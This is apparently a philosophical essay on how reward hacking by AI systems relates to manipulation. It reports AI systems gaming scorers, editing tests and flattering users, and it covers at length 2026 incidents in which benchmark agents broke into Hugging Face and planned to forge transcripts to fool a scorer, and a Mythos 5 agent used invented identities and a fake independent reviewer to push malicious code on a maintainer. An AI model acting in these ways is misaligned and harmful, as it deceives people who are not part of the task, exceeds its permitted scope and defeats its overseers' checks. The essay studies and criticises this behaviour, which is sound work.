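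The test seems slightly too broad. A short-sighted system might sometimes recommend true crime by chance and learn that people who have just seen one such video tend to click on another. It would not have learned this if its recommendations had no influence on users, so under the test it counts as exploiting its influence. But it never recommends a video in order to change anyone's taste. Sacrificing immediate clicks is better evidence of that aim, and the political recommender did this when it recommended articles that its users seldom clicked on.

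That system learned how much reward to expect from each source given only the user's record of clicks. It did not need to represent anyone's opinions to do this, and what it learned is enough to meet the explanatory condition.

Intent is harder to judge, but a system with no concept of opinion might still pass the test of whether it would act differently if the effect were already assured. Suppose researchers gave it a left-wing user who already clicked on nearly every left-wing article. If it stopped showing right-wing articles, that would suggest it had been using them to make users click more reliably. If it still showed them, that would be more like the robot hand's fixed habit. The political recommender did adapt to different users, which is some evidence that it was using the articles for this purpose. At most, though, it intended to make people click more reliably, and it did this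 by polarising them without having any concept of polarisation.

A system can pursue an incentive to change people without manipulating them. Carroll and colleagues mention systems that order maths exercises to help students learn. Such a system may set problems that a student gets wrong today so that she will do better next week. Like the far-sighted recommender, it gives up reward now to change her, but it would be odd to call this manipulation.

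The two cases differ in how the influence works. The student knows that the exercises are meant to change her, and they do so by improving her understanding. Nadia reasonably assumes that the site recommends a video because it predicts she will like it. The far-sighted system instead recommends the video she is less likely to want, because of how watching it will change her. If the site labels that video "picked for you", it tricks her about why she is seeing it, even though every video is exactly what it appears to be. She would have much less to complain about if she had asked the site to help her develop new tastes.

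The political recommender is a clearer case. It shows people articles they dislike to provoke them into clicking on others, and it gives them no better reason to hold their views. If its users were real, Pepp and her co-authors could call it manipulative for the same reason as their imaginary Instagram algorithm. Klenk could too, if training can give a system an aim, because this system would provoke people whether or not that helped them see any reasons.

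### Whether anything is hacked

Krueger and colleagues call it a form of cheating when a news recommender makes its users easier to predict, because it has changed the task instead of solving it as intended. That description is fair if the designers wanted better predictions of what people already like. But if the company only wants clicks, the system has done its task very well.

The formal definition of hackability makes the disagreement precise because it compares a proxy reward with a particular true reward. If the true reward is the company's and the company values only clicks, it is the same as the proxy. The true-crime plan then scores 1.2 and the gardening plan 1.0 on both, and no change of policy can raise one reward while lowering the other. If the true reward is how well the recommendations suit Nadia's original taste, the true-crime plan scores 0.6 and the gardening plan 1.0.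 Switching to true crime then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, as circling in the lagoon did for the boat.

Nadia did not set the measure, so her complaint is not that the system hacked its reward. The system has not tampered with its reward either, since the site still counts every click correctly. Kasirzadeh and Evans make this point against earlier work that classified influencing users as reward tampering. They prefer the term "transition tampering" because the system has changed how its surroundings respond to it but left the reward function unchanged.

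A company may not want clicks regardless of the consequences. Users who regret their habits may leave, regulators may step in, and the companies that demoted clickbait presumably cared about more than clicks. For such a company, the far-sighted recommender may well be hacking its reward. But whether it is depends on facts about the company that don't change what happens to Nadia.

Suppose the site's managers did not foresee the shift to true crime and would have disliked it at first. Then an analyst shows them that it raises revenue, and they decide to keep it. The system is now doing what its owners want, so it is no longer reward hacking. But it still recommends the same videos to Nadia for the same reason, so if it was manipulating her before the decision, it still is.

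A reward that matched the designers' wishes more closely would have helped the boat's owners but would not help Nadia, because the recommender's reward already matches the managers' wishes, which do not include her interests.

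## Agents that attacked a scorer and pressed a stranger in 2026

The assistants and recommenders influenced the same people whose ratings or clicks supplied their reward. An agent with internet access can pursue a score without changing what anyone thinks, and it can also try to trick people who play no part in scoring it. Agents did both in July 2026, during tests of how well AI systems can break into computers.

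### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, the agent must use a specified weakness in a program to obtain a hidden piece of data, called a flag. According to the instructions, an agent would fail if it got the flag any other way. Some tasks are impossible under this rule because the weakness does not give access to the flag. OpenAI reports that 198 of the tasks have never been solved by any model.

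OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but some found a way to leave messages for one another. Most of these agents had impossible tasks. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 that no model had solved.

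Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, but they didn't think submitting it would be enough. They had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would check their transcripts, the records of what each agent had done, and fail any agent that had not used the intended weakness. METR believes that OpenAI's version of ExploitGym made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flag. Instead, hundreds of them looked for ways to fool or alter the scorer they imagined. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and got into parts of its internal systems.

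### What the agents were looking for

Early accounts described the attack as a search for answers, and Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models sought them in Hugging Face's datasets to pass the test. METR later concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scorer worked. It had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 expressed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60, and solutions or records for about 30.

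The agents' situation supports METR's reading. They could already calculate the flags, and many were convinced that their tasks had no legitimate solution, so they needed a way to make a flag look honestly obtained. A stolen answer would not have helped much, but records of earlier attempts might have shown them what the scorer checked.

OpenAI still writes that the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online. The two accounts may describe much the same behaviour, since an agent could want a record of someone else's attempt for either reason. METR warns that the motives were often hard to tell apart and that it did not inspect the classifications in detail. Many agents had no clear plan and hoped to find something useful. It is well established that the agents talked to one another, attacked Hugging Face and discussed the scorer, but the ranking of their motives is an inference.

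Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so that others could learn from the results. One agent promised to run such an experiment and then tried to put it off. Another urged it to keep its word, arguing that its score was already lost and that the result would save hundreds of others. Volunteers often believed they would fail anyway, so they were giving up less than it seems. Even so, an agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to volunteer.

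The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this in its reasoning, noted that the task was impossible and that its peers were attacking too, and decided to continue.

### Fooling software and fooling people

At least a fifth of the agents in METR's sample showed a clear interest in falsifying their own transcripts. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained false entries, though METR found only small tests of the technique. When METR saw agents reason about doing this, they always had the automated scorer in mind and not a human reader, even though forging a record of one's own conduct would seem to be an attempt to make someone believe something false. OpenAI likewise found little evidence that the agents tried to thwart human reviewers.

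The agents thought the scorer was a language model that would read their transcripts. If they had expected a human reader, the same forgery would have been an attempt at trickery in the ordinary sense. As with the robot hand, whether the behaviour involves manipulation depends partly on who the scorer is. Here it depends on who the agents thought the scorer was, because nothing was reading the transcripts to check for cheating.

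A few of the agents' actions at Hugging Face come closer to manipulating people. One agent submitted harmful code with a description that made it sound like a routine diagnostic test, which could have misled an employee who read it. METR lists this among the strongest examples it found of attempts to avoid detection by people. Such examples were rare, and the attack as a whole relied instead on software faults and on passwords and similar credentials that people had left exposed. Hugging Face could complain of a break-in even if nobody there had been misled.

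METR's search may have missed some deception. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the attack, to read transcripts too long for people to read in full. The agent that summarised the submission to Hugging Face did not make clear that the submission was malicious and deceptive. METR found no sign that its analysis agents were lying, but could not rule this out.

### The maintainer and his false reviewers

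The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered the other incident on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI had been comparing two simulated computer networks by asking agents to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. It tested seven models in 122 runs. In 10 of these, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

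Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so they are weak evidence of how often models behave like this. AISI had also created unusual conditions by deliberately giving the agents open internet access and switching off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were not allowed to do online.

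The agent found an open-source project and apparently concluded, by mistake, that it was connected to the challenge. It proposed a change containing harmful code, then tried to get it approved by the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. According to a summary from AISI's technical report, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the agent emailed two maintainers under invented identities and used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer.

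SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that a student warned the maintainer that the code was malicious. The agent denied it. It then used a second account to claim to have checked the code and found nothing wrong, and used its first account to thank the second for the independent verification. The maintainer refused the change.

This is trickery by any ordinary standard, because the agent invented an independent review, which would have been a good reason to trust the code. AISI also says that the agent used its false identities to pressure the maintainer. The published details show the trickery more clearly than the pressure, but this kind of trick can also create pressure. If two people have publicly vouched for a change, turning it down means contradicting both of them, which is uncomfortable even if one person is behind both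 identities. On the pressure account, making a refusal unpleasant in this way can itself be manipulative.

### What the agent was trying to do

AISI concludes that the agent took these actions to complete the challenge. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led agents to believe they couldn't solve the challenge within its rules, which may have pushed them towards other methods. But the mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because in some runs an agent acted this way even with the instructions it needed.

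There is unusually direct evidence that the agent intended to change the maintainer's mind. According to a summary of its reasoning, the agent planned to delay the second account's comment so that it "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". The summary may not reproduce the original reasoning exactly, but the agent's actions fit it. The false endorsement came after the student's warning had made approval less likely. If the maintainer had already accepted the code, the agent would have had no use for the endorsement.

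AISI is unsure how far the agent recognised that it was dealing with real people. The agent may have believed for some or all of the time that the project and its maintainer were part of the test. Suppose a man playing an online game lies to a guard to get through a gate. He thinks the game's program controls the guard, but a stranger does. The man meant the guard to believe him, and he tried to deceive a real person, but he did not know that the guard was one.

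Accounts of manipulation differ on how much it matters whether the agent thought the decision-maker was real. Baron requires recklessness towards the other person, and it is hard to be reckless towards someone you reasonably take to be fictional. For Pepp and her co-authors it should matter less. The agent invented a reviewer because endorsements tend to influence whoever decides, and that explanation holds even if it thought the decision-maker was fictional.

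### Whether either was reward hacking

Both incidents happened during evaluations, and an evaluation score is not necessarily a training reward. Neither METR nor AISI suggests that the agents would have received a training reward for succeeding. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also did not tamper with a reward, since they did not interfere with the process that had trained them. Their attack was an attempt at task gaming, because they tried to pass in a way that their instructions ruled out.

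OpenAI nevertheless calls it reward hacking, which fits the wider sense of the term. The behaviour may also be linked to training, because OpenAI found that the models had earlier been rewarded for similar behaviour. One agent, asked to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, found a way to reach the original, copied it and was rewarded. OpenAI says that such cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. The models may therefore have exploited a misspecified reward in training and carried the habit into the evaluation. This explanation is plausible but rests on OpenAI's own analysis, because METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose.

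There is no comparable evidence about the Mythos 5 agent. AISI describes its deception as a by-product of pursuing the task, and AISI's account does not show that training ever rewarded the model for tricking strangers. The agent might still have been attempting task gaming. If the harmful code had somehow led it to the protected data, it would have solved the challenge by a method AISI did not want.

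But the maintainer was not the scorer. A student might tell a caretaker that a professor has sent her to fetch some papers, so that he will unlock the office where the exam questions are. She would be manipulating the caretaker, and she would be cheating when she used the questions. She could cheat without manipulating anyone by climbing in through the window. She could also tell the caretaker the same lie to get back a coat she had left in the office, which would not be cheating.

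### When the attempt fails

The maintainer refused, so the agent did not manipulate him into accepting the code, just as a lawyer has not persuaded a jury that votes against her. But people can behave manipulatively without getting their way, as a lawyer can argue well and lose.

Several accounts support calling the agent's behaviour manipulative. Noggle's 1996 account and Klenk's both concern what a manipulator tries to do, not whether it works. Klenk's example of a car buyer who notices what the salesman is doing applies here. The agent would have acted the same way up to the moment of refusal even if the student had never looked at the code and the maintainer had been less careful.

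Pepp and her co-authors' account is less clear on this point. They describe a machine as manipulating someone when it influences her, which suggests that an attempt with no effect does not count. But a behaviour can meet their explanatory condition even when it fails on a particular occasion, just as a firefly's imitation flash is still a lure when the male flies past.

Whether the attempts failed matters more when judging the harm. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it says several attempts came close to succeeding and only human vigilance stopped them.

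The attack on Hugging Face also failed. The agents got into the company's systems, but METR found that they never discovered a general way past the scorer during the period it studied, and there is no evidence that the break-in raised anyone's score. It is therefore more accurate to call the break-in attempted reward hacking, and to call what the Mythos 5 agent did attempted manipulation, since the maintainer saw through it. Anyone who thinks the agent's failure means it wasn't manipulative should also hesitate to call the break-in reward hacking.

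### Cheating and manipulation apart

During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent found that it could send email from a system the agents had broken into. It considered politely asking the owner of a restricted dataset for access, but thought this might be social engineering, which in security means deceiving or pressing people into doing things. It asked the other agents for consent, and dropped the idea after one of them vetoed the email for the same reason.

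A truthful email would not have been manipulation, and a single veto is weak evidence of how the agents would have behaved at other times. But it does show that an agent can be willing to break into a company's computers for a score and still refuse to try to influence a stranger. The Mythos 5 agent, given a similar task and also run with safeguards switched off, invented people to win a stranger's trust.

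The two kinds of behaviour also differ in whose permission matters. If AISI had told its agents that any route to the protected data was acceptable, the Mythos 5 agent would have broken no rule of the challenge, but it would still have been trying to trick the maintainer, who had not agreed to take part in a test.

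## Where the comparison with a human manipulator holds and where it fails

The agent that invented a reviewer tried to influence someone who had no part in scoring it, while the boat that circled for points influenced nobody. The other cases fall between these two. The table sorts them by questions drawn from the accounts of manipulation and treats simulated users as people.

| Case | Influences a person? | Occurs because of that influence? | Trickery or pressure? | Intended? | Indifferent to the person's reasons? | Verdict |
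|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat that circles for points | No | – | – | – | – | Reward hacking only |
| Robot hand that seems to grasp | Yes | Yes | Trickery | No | If training supplies an aim | Both* |
| Model that edits its own reward | No | – | – | – | – | Reward hacking only |
| Coding agent that alters a test | As a side effect | No | – | No | – | Reward hacking only |
| Assistant that convinces raters of wrong answers | Yes | Yes | Trickery | No clear evidence | If training supplies an aim | Both* |
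| Assistant that encourages a user's addiction | Yes | Yes | Trickery | Some evidence | If training supplies an aim | Both* |
| Recommender that provokes users into clicking | Yes | Yes | Trickery | Partly | If training supplies an aim | Manipulation only* |
| Agents that broke into Hugging Face | Hardly | Rarely | A little trickery | Rarely | – | Reward hacking only (attempted) |
| Agent that invented a reviewer | It tried to | Yes | Both | Yes | Yes | Manipulation only (attempted) |

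An asterisk marks a verdict that may change if manipulation requires intent. The robot hand would then be reward hacking only, and the recommender might be neither. The verdict on the recommender also assumes that its owners want only clicks. If they would object to what it does to people's opinions, it counts as both reward hacking and manipulation.

The case of the invented reviewer is the closest to ordinary human manipulation. This case counts as manipulation only because the maintainer did not score the agent. The agent's larger plan may well have been an attempt at task gaming.

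A case counts as both reward hacking and manipulation when a system gets its reward by manipulating the person who supplies it, and the people who set the measure did not want it to.

### People who game a measure

The same distinction applies to human cheats. A student who copies a classmate's homework and submits it to a website that marks it automatically has gamed a measure, and her mark does not depend on anyone's beliefs. If a teacher marks the homework and would give nothing for copied work, her mark depends on his believing that the work is hers. She is then tricking him, as the robot hand tricked its raters, but unlike the robot hand, she knows she is doing it.

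An employee who flatters his boss is closer to the assistants. Suppose his manager bases bonuses on her impression of who works hard, and he praises her judgement every morning. He gets a larger bonus by influencing her feelings, without doing more work, which is not what the company wanted. A colleague whose bonus depends on how many phone calls he makes might ring the speaking clock forty times a day. He also games his measure, but he does it without influencing anyone.

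*Rotten Apples* (2003), by the economists Jacob and Levitt, studied a much larger case. Every May, children in Chicago's public schools took multiple-choice tests in reading and mathematics on machine-scanned answer sheets. Before sending the sheets off, school staff "cleaned" them by erasing stray marks and darkening faint ones, so they had a chance to change answers. Jacob and Levitt had each pupil's answer to every question from 1993 to 2000, covering more than 700,000 pupil-years, and looked for two signs of cheating.

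One sign was a large rise in a class's scores that did not last, since pupils whose teacher has corrected their answers have not learned anything. For each class, Jacob and Levitt calculated

fluctuation = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

where a rank of 0.95 means a bigger gain than 95 per cent of comparable classes. A class with a rank of 0.95 one year and 0.10 the next scores about 1.71, while a class in the middle both years scores 0.5.

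The other sign was a suspicious pattern of answers, such as half a class giving identical answers to the same run of questions, or pupils missing easy questions and getting hard ones right.

Suspicious answers and large score fluctuations can each have an innocent cause. The two were largely unrelated among classes with ordinary-looking answers, but large fluctuations were far more common in classes with the most suspicious answers. Jacob and Levitt treated this excess as cheating and found it in 3.4 to 5.6 per cent of classes a year, depending on their thresholds.

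Jacob and Levitt consider 4 to 5 per cent a minimum because their method misses most mild cheating. When they corrected three consecutive answers for a quarter of a class, the method caught the change only 4 per cent of the time. False accusations seem to be less of a problem, since it found no cheating when they assigned pupils at random to imaginary classes. Chicago Booth's *The Cheating Curve* reports that Arne Duncan, the new head of the city's schools, approached them in 2002 after reading their research. They then retested some classes under conditions that prevented teachers from cheating. Scores fell sharply in the suspected classes, while the other classes kept their gains.

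A teacher who changed answers was tampering with the data behind the measure, like an agent that adds fake diamonds to its own view. Jacob and Levitt left out a milder practice. The tests didn't penalize wrong guesses, and in many classes almost every pupil's sheet ended in a long run of the same letter. Teachers may have filled in the blanks themselves, but a teacher could also say he had told pupils to answer "C" to anything they hadn't reached. That advice would exploit the scoring rule as written, as the boat did.

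It is less clear whether the teachers manipulated anyone, since the scanner is not a person. If a certain score automatically kept a school off probation, officials had to accept it, just as Rudinow's psychiatrist had to admit the man she knew was pretending. If officials used the scores to judge how well a school was teaching, the altered sheets misled them, and a teacher who altered the sheets to mislead them was tricking people.

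Cheating rose sharply in low-achieving classes after 1996, when the tests began to matter more for them, and was less common in classes with many pupils whose scores did not count. So the teachers apparently cared about the consequences of the scores, but the evidence doesn't show whether they meant to get those consequences by changing anyone's mind. Jacob and Levitt could not even tell whether teachers had altered the answer sheets, given out answers during the test or taught the questions beforehand.

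Jacob and Levitt use the word "manipulation" for teaching to the test and for placing more pupils in special education. So researchers outside AI also call any distortion of a measure manipulation.

### What the manipulator gets out of it

The flattering employee wants his bonus and will enjoy spending it. The robot hand gets no comparable benefit from reward, and it will still cover the object after training ends and the rewards stop. If a manipulator must benefit from what he does, the hand is not a manipulator.

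But people can manipulate without profiting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Tonya, who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. Irving uses a manipulative tactic to keep her from returning. He does it entirely for her sake, and he may be right to do it, but it is still manipulation.

The difference matters more for prevention. Chicago's teachers cared about the consequences of the tests, so they responded when those consequences changed. A school district could probably reduce cheating just by announcing that a test would no longer count. An announcement wouldn't affect the robot hand, so its designers would have to retrain it.

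Some language models are more like the teachers in this respect. OpenAI's o3 changed its behaviour according to what it believed its grader rewarded, so an announcement it believed might well affect it, whether or not it benefited from the reward.

### Habits that nobody chose

The employee could have decided not to flatter his manager. An assistant may flatter people only because flattering replies earned more reward in training, without ever having weighed flattery against honesty. Its behaviour then seems more like a reflex than manipulation.

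However, a lot of human manipulation begins in a similar way. A child who finds that sulking gets attention will sulk more, and some adults keep such habits for life. Len Bowers, a professor of psychiatric nursing quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writes that for some patients with personality disorders manipulative behaviour is "an integral part of their interpersonal style". It would be strange for a theory to imply that these patients, or children, cannot act manipulatively. One can say instead that they do, but are less blameworthy because of their age or condition.

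The same is true of a trained system. Its training is a reason to blame it less for its behaviour, but not a reason to deny that the behaviour is manipulative.

The comparison with children is imperfect, because most children learn to notice what they are doing and can then stop, which the robot hand could not do. Language models can describe their own behaviour, and o3 often recognised that its plan went against what the user wanted. But in METR's tests, telling it not to cheat made almost no difference.

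### Seeing the target as a person

Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". This is a criticism because the manipulator could have reasoned with the other person but chose to treat her as something to operate. A recommender whose only data on a user is her record of clicks never had that choice, and without a concept of a person it cannot treat her as less than one.

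Massimo Renzo's account helps to show how much of Mills's point still applies. He argues that manipulators take over a person's ability to respond to reasons and turn it against her, rather than bypassing it. The invented evidence in the reading task worked this way. Raters accepted wrong answers because they were trying to follow the evidence, and someone who ignored evidence would have been harder to fool. A system can exploit this ability without recognising it, as a cuckoo chick exploits its foster parents' care without understanding it.

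This does not make the reading model a manipulator on Renzo's account, because he requires the interference to be intentional. But his description of what happens to the victim fits the raters well, whatever information the model had about them.

For some language models, the difference may not exist. The therapy assistant planned to leave out the harms of methamphetamine when it talked to Pedro, who was three days clean. Hiding a consideration from someone only makes sense if it might change his mind. If the written plan reflects what actually guided the assistant, it was treating Pedro as someone who responds to reasons and was keeping one from him.

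### Norms that the system does not hold

Under Noggle's original account, whether someone counts as a manipulator depends on their own view of what people ought to believe or feel, so a system with no such view does not count as one.

Some plainly manipulative people also escape this test. Werner describes a racist school principal who talks to a pupil in a way meant to frighten her and stop her from thinking clearly. He does this because he considers her group inferior and sincerely believes that she ought to be fearful and submissive. By his own standards, he is improving her. Werner finds it implausible that this should stop the principal's behaviour from being manipulative. If the principal can manipulate his pupil without breaking any norm he holds, then a machine's lack of norms does not settle whether it manipulates.

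One can still insist that manipulators must be culpable. Werner considers this option for Egon, the narcissist who thinks other people's feelings are ideal when they serve him. Egon may be a clinical case and not to blame. If manipulation requires culpability, a blameless Egon would not be a manipulator, and neither would a blameless machine. This view is consistent, but it makes it hard to warn anyone about Egon without first establishing whether he is responsible for his character. It seems better to decide whether someone manipulates before deciding how much to blame him.

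It is also uncertain which systems hold norms. o3 could apply its user's standard to its own plans, but a system can apply a norm without holding it, just as a tourist can know the local rules about crossing the road without caring about them.

### When the victim built the incentive

OpenAI's researchers chose the camera angle that the robot hand exploited, and a developer who trains an assistant on approval rewards whatever wins approval. It may seem odd for them to complain that a system deceived them.

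Yet employers often make complaints like this. Chicago's school authorities decided how much the tests would matter, and some of their teachers responded by cheating. The Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper, reports that the statistical evidence led to six teachers being fired and three principals being reprimanded. Few people would say that the authorities lost their right to complain by making the tests important, or that a manager's vanity excuses an employee's flattery.

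However, the authorities offered an incentive to teachers whose characters were already formed, and most of them do not seem to have cheated, at least not in the blatant way that Jacob and Levitt could detect. The robot hand had no earlier commitment to honesty that could have outweighed the reward, and the reward itself made it into something that misleads people. OpenAI's researchers therefore had much less reason to complain about the hand than the school authorities had to complain about the teachers.

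Language models are harder to classify, because they often have established tendencies before this kind of training begins. For example, the model that Williams and colleagues trained to please simulated users had already been through safety training. One could say that whoever set up the new training corrupted the model.

This seems the most important of the differences, but it affects only complaints by the people who built the incentive. At most companies, neither the raters nor the users designed the reward. The maintainer whom the Mythos 5 agent tried to trick had nothing to do with the test. What these people can complain about depends on what makes manipulation wrong.

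### Why manipulation is wrong

Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. Baron holds a more moderate view, on which manipulation is presumed wrong but the presumption can fail, as it does for bluffing in a game. Even where the presumption holds, something more important can outweigh it, such as saving the people the bomb would have killed. Raters who have agreed to a test of whether a model can fool them are somewhat like card players, unlike raters whose ordinary job is to say which answers are good.

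The most obvious objection to manipulation is that it harms people, and that harm does not depend on anyone's intentions. If an assistant encourages someone to take methamphetamine, the drug does the same damage whether the assistant acted from a plan, a learned habit or a mistake. But harm does not fully explain what is wrong with manipulation. Irving's manipulation helps Tonya by keeping her away from her partner, yet it would have been better to help her honestly.

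Many philosophers appeal instead to autonomy, a person's ability to run her life by her own decisions. Sarah Buss disagrees, arguing that manipulation normally leaves the victim to make her own choice and that an autonomous person would not reject every manipulative influence. Courtship, for example, involves a good deal of it. Defenders of autonomy can reply that false beliefs make someone less able to achieve what she has chosen, even if nobody has taken the choice from her.

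If that reply is right, a machine can reduce someone's autonomy without being responsible for anything. If a traveller is misled into believing that a booking has gone through, his plans are spoiled whether a con man or a badly trained assistant misled him. A misprint in a timetable would also spoil his plans, but it would not by itself wrong him. When nobody is responsible, the damage to autonomy, like the harm, is bad for the person and may give someone a duty to prevent it, but it is not yet a wrong that someone has done.

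Another explanation, drawn from Kant, is that manipulation is disrespectful because it treats a person as a device to operate. This explanation is the hardest to apply to a machine that does not understand people, since only someone capable of respect can be disrespectful. However, the disrespect may come from the people behind the machine. Suppose a company learns that its assistant flatters lonely users into spending more time with it, and keeps training it on their approval because this is profitable. The company is using those users even if none of its staff has ever spoken to one of them.

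Patricia Greenspan suggests that wrongful manipulation breaks the terms of a relationship, which vary between relationships. This explains why flattery is worse from a therapy chatbot than from a clothes shop, since users who go to the chatbot for help expect it to put their interests first. The company that markets the chatbot as a therapist encourages this expectation, so the company can break the terms even if the chatbot understands nothing about them.

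Sophie Gibert goes further and argues that manipulation is never wrong simply because it is manipulation. When it is wrong, it infringes some other right. This view is useful for judging machines, because we can ask what a travel company owes its customer without deciding what its software intended. A customer who has paid for a service has a right to be told whether he has a room, and the company infringes that right if its assistant tells him he has one when he does not.

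But Gibert's view works only if every wrongful case violates a right, and we should have independent reason to think that right exists. Flattery is a hard case because it isn't obvious that people have a right not to be told what they want to hear, yet something seems wrong with an assistant that tells Mateo he should shout at his family more.

### Who should answer for it

Developers are the obvious candidates because they choose the reward, decide what to test before release, and usually profit from the product. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the idea that an algorithm is manipulative when its designer took too little care to prevent it from influencing users in manipulative ways.

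This idea has an awkward result as a definition of manipulation. Suppose two companies have assistants that deceive users in exactly the same way. One company tested its assistant thoroughly but was unlucky and missed the deception, while the other did no testing. Under this definition only the second assistant is manipulative, though both companies' users have the same complaint. The idea works better as an account of blame, where both assistants manipulate people but only the second company is at fault.

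How much care a developer should take depends on what it could have foreseen. OpenAI's researchers understandably did not foresee the circling boat in 2016, and the imaginary Instagram engineer in Pepp and her co-authors' example had a similar excuse. A developer that trains on users' approval today has much less excuse, because the withdrawal of the GPT-4o update and published experiments on flattery have made the danger well known.

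But developers often share control with others. AISI gave its agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters before one agent tried to trick a maintainer. Users reinforce flattery when they approve of it, but each user contributes very little and seldom knows how a company will use their clicks, so it seems unfair to blame them.

The case for holding the system itself responsible is strongest when it planned a deception, as the Mythos 5 agent apparently did. We would blame a person who invented a reviewer and timed the reviewer's comment to look independent. But we normally reserve blame for people who can understand the complaint and might change because of it. A developer can change a system by retraining it, whether or not the system understands what it did.

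The debate about free will gives another reason for hesitation. Philosophers there use "manipulation" for cases in which someone reprograms most of a person's mental states, for instance by altering her brain, which is much more drastic than flattery or guilt trips. Most people think that the victim does not act freely afterwards. A language model's training sets all of its weights, so the model looks more like a victim of reprogramming than like someone who chose to deceive.

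Some philosophers would reply that the same reasoning threatens everybody's responsibility. If earlier events determine every event, they argue, people's genes and upbringing leave them in much the same position as the victim. But this argument gives more reason to doubt that humans are responsible than to believe that machines are. Blaming a system also has a practical disadvantage, since a company whose assistant has misled a customer has an incentive to blame the assistant instead of itself.

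Sometimes nobody is to blame. A developer may have tested carefully and still missed an effect that no one had seen before, in a system too simple to be responsible for anything. The law can still give the victim a remedy by making someone pay without finding fault. Some legal systems hold people who keep dangerous animals liable in this way, however careful they were.

For most of the cases in the table, it is more reasonable to hold the people who trained and deployed the system responsible than the system itself. They could have changed the reward, and they can still compensate anyone the system harmed. The Mythos 5 agent is the hardest case for this view because it did most of what a human deceiver does, but nobody has shown that it could understand blame in a way that would make blaming it worthwhile.

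### The European Union's ban

European law also focuses on the people behind the system. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act bans selling, supplying or using an AI system that employs subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the ..." of people, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2025).

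The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* sets out the further conditions. The technique must appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, leading her to make one she would not otherwise have made. The result must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to her or to others. The ban applies to providers, who supply a system, and deployers, who use it, so nobody has to decide whether the system itself is responsible.

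The words "or the effect" suggest that intent does not matter, while "purposefully" suggests that it does. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines try to reconcile them. The law firm Freshfields reports that the guidelines define a purposefully manipulative technique as one that is designed to influence, alter or control someone's behaviour, or that "objectively" aims to. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the ban can therefore apply even if the provider did not intend any harm. An exception covers incidental manipulation that the provider has taken appropriate measures to prevent.

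This is close to the view that training can supply an aim. An assistant that learned to mislead people because doing so earned approval could be said to aim objectively at influencing them, though no one at the company wanted this and the assistant may not represent the aim. This reading is plausible but not certain. The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) describes the guidelines as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

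Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, proposed a narrower reading while the law was still a draft. They would identify purposefully manipulative techniques by three of Carroll and colleagues' axes: incentive, intent and covertness. Under their proposal, a system intends an outcome only if it had other options, can recognise when the outcome has happened, predicts that its action will cause the outcome, and gains from it.

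They also define deception as intentional in this sense, but give the robot hand as an example of a deceptive system. The hand does not seem to meet their definition, because it could not recognise when a rater was convinced. The guidelines' broader reading avoids this problem because it doesn't require the system to recognise its effect on anyone.

The requirement of significant harm excludes many cases. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and under the guidelines, its significance depends on how severe and widespread it is, how long it lasts, whether it can be reversed, and how vulnerable the affected people are. An assistant that persuades a recovering addict to take methamphetamine would probably meet this requirement, while one that tells everyone their poems are wonderful probably would not.

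Recommenders are harder to judge. The ban concerns distorted behaviour, and Franklin and colleagues argued that it should also mention preferences, because a system could change what people want long before they act on it. The guidelines partly address this by covering subliminal techniques that affect how people form values and opinions. But the Future of Privacy Forum points out that political targeting can significantly affect people without significantly harming them, so a recommender that polarises its users might be lawful even if it manipulates them.

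The ban could also apply where most philosophical accounts would find no manipulation. Suppose a coding agent edits a test only to make it pass, and its user relies on the result and releases software that loses her customers' savings. The agent did not aim to mislead her, and it did not learn to edit tests because doing so misleads people. Yet the guidelines cover deceptive techniques even when the provider and deployer did not mean to deceive anyone, and the loss would be significant. The company behind the agent might answer that the deception was incidental and that it had taken precautions. It might also compare the false pass to a chatbot's hallucinations, which the guidelines do not treat as prohibited if the provider has warned users about them.

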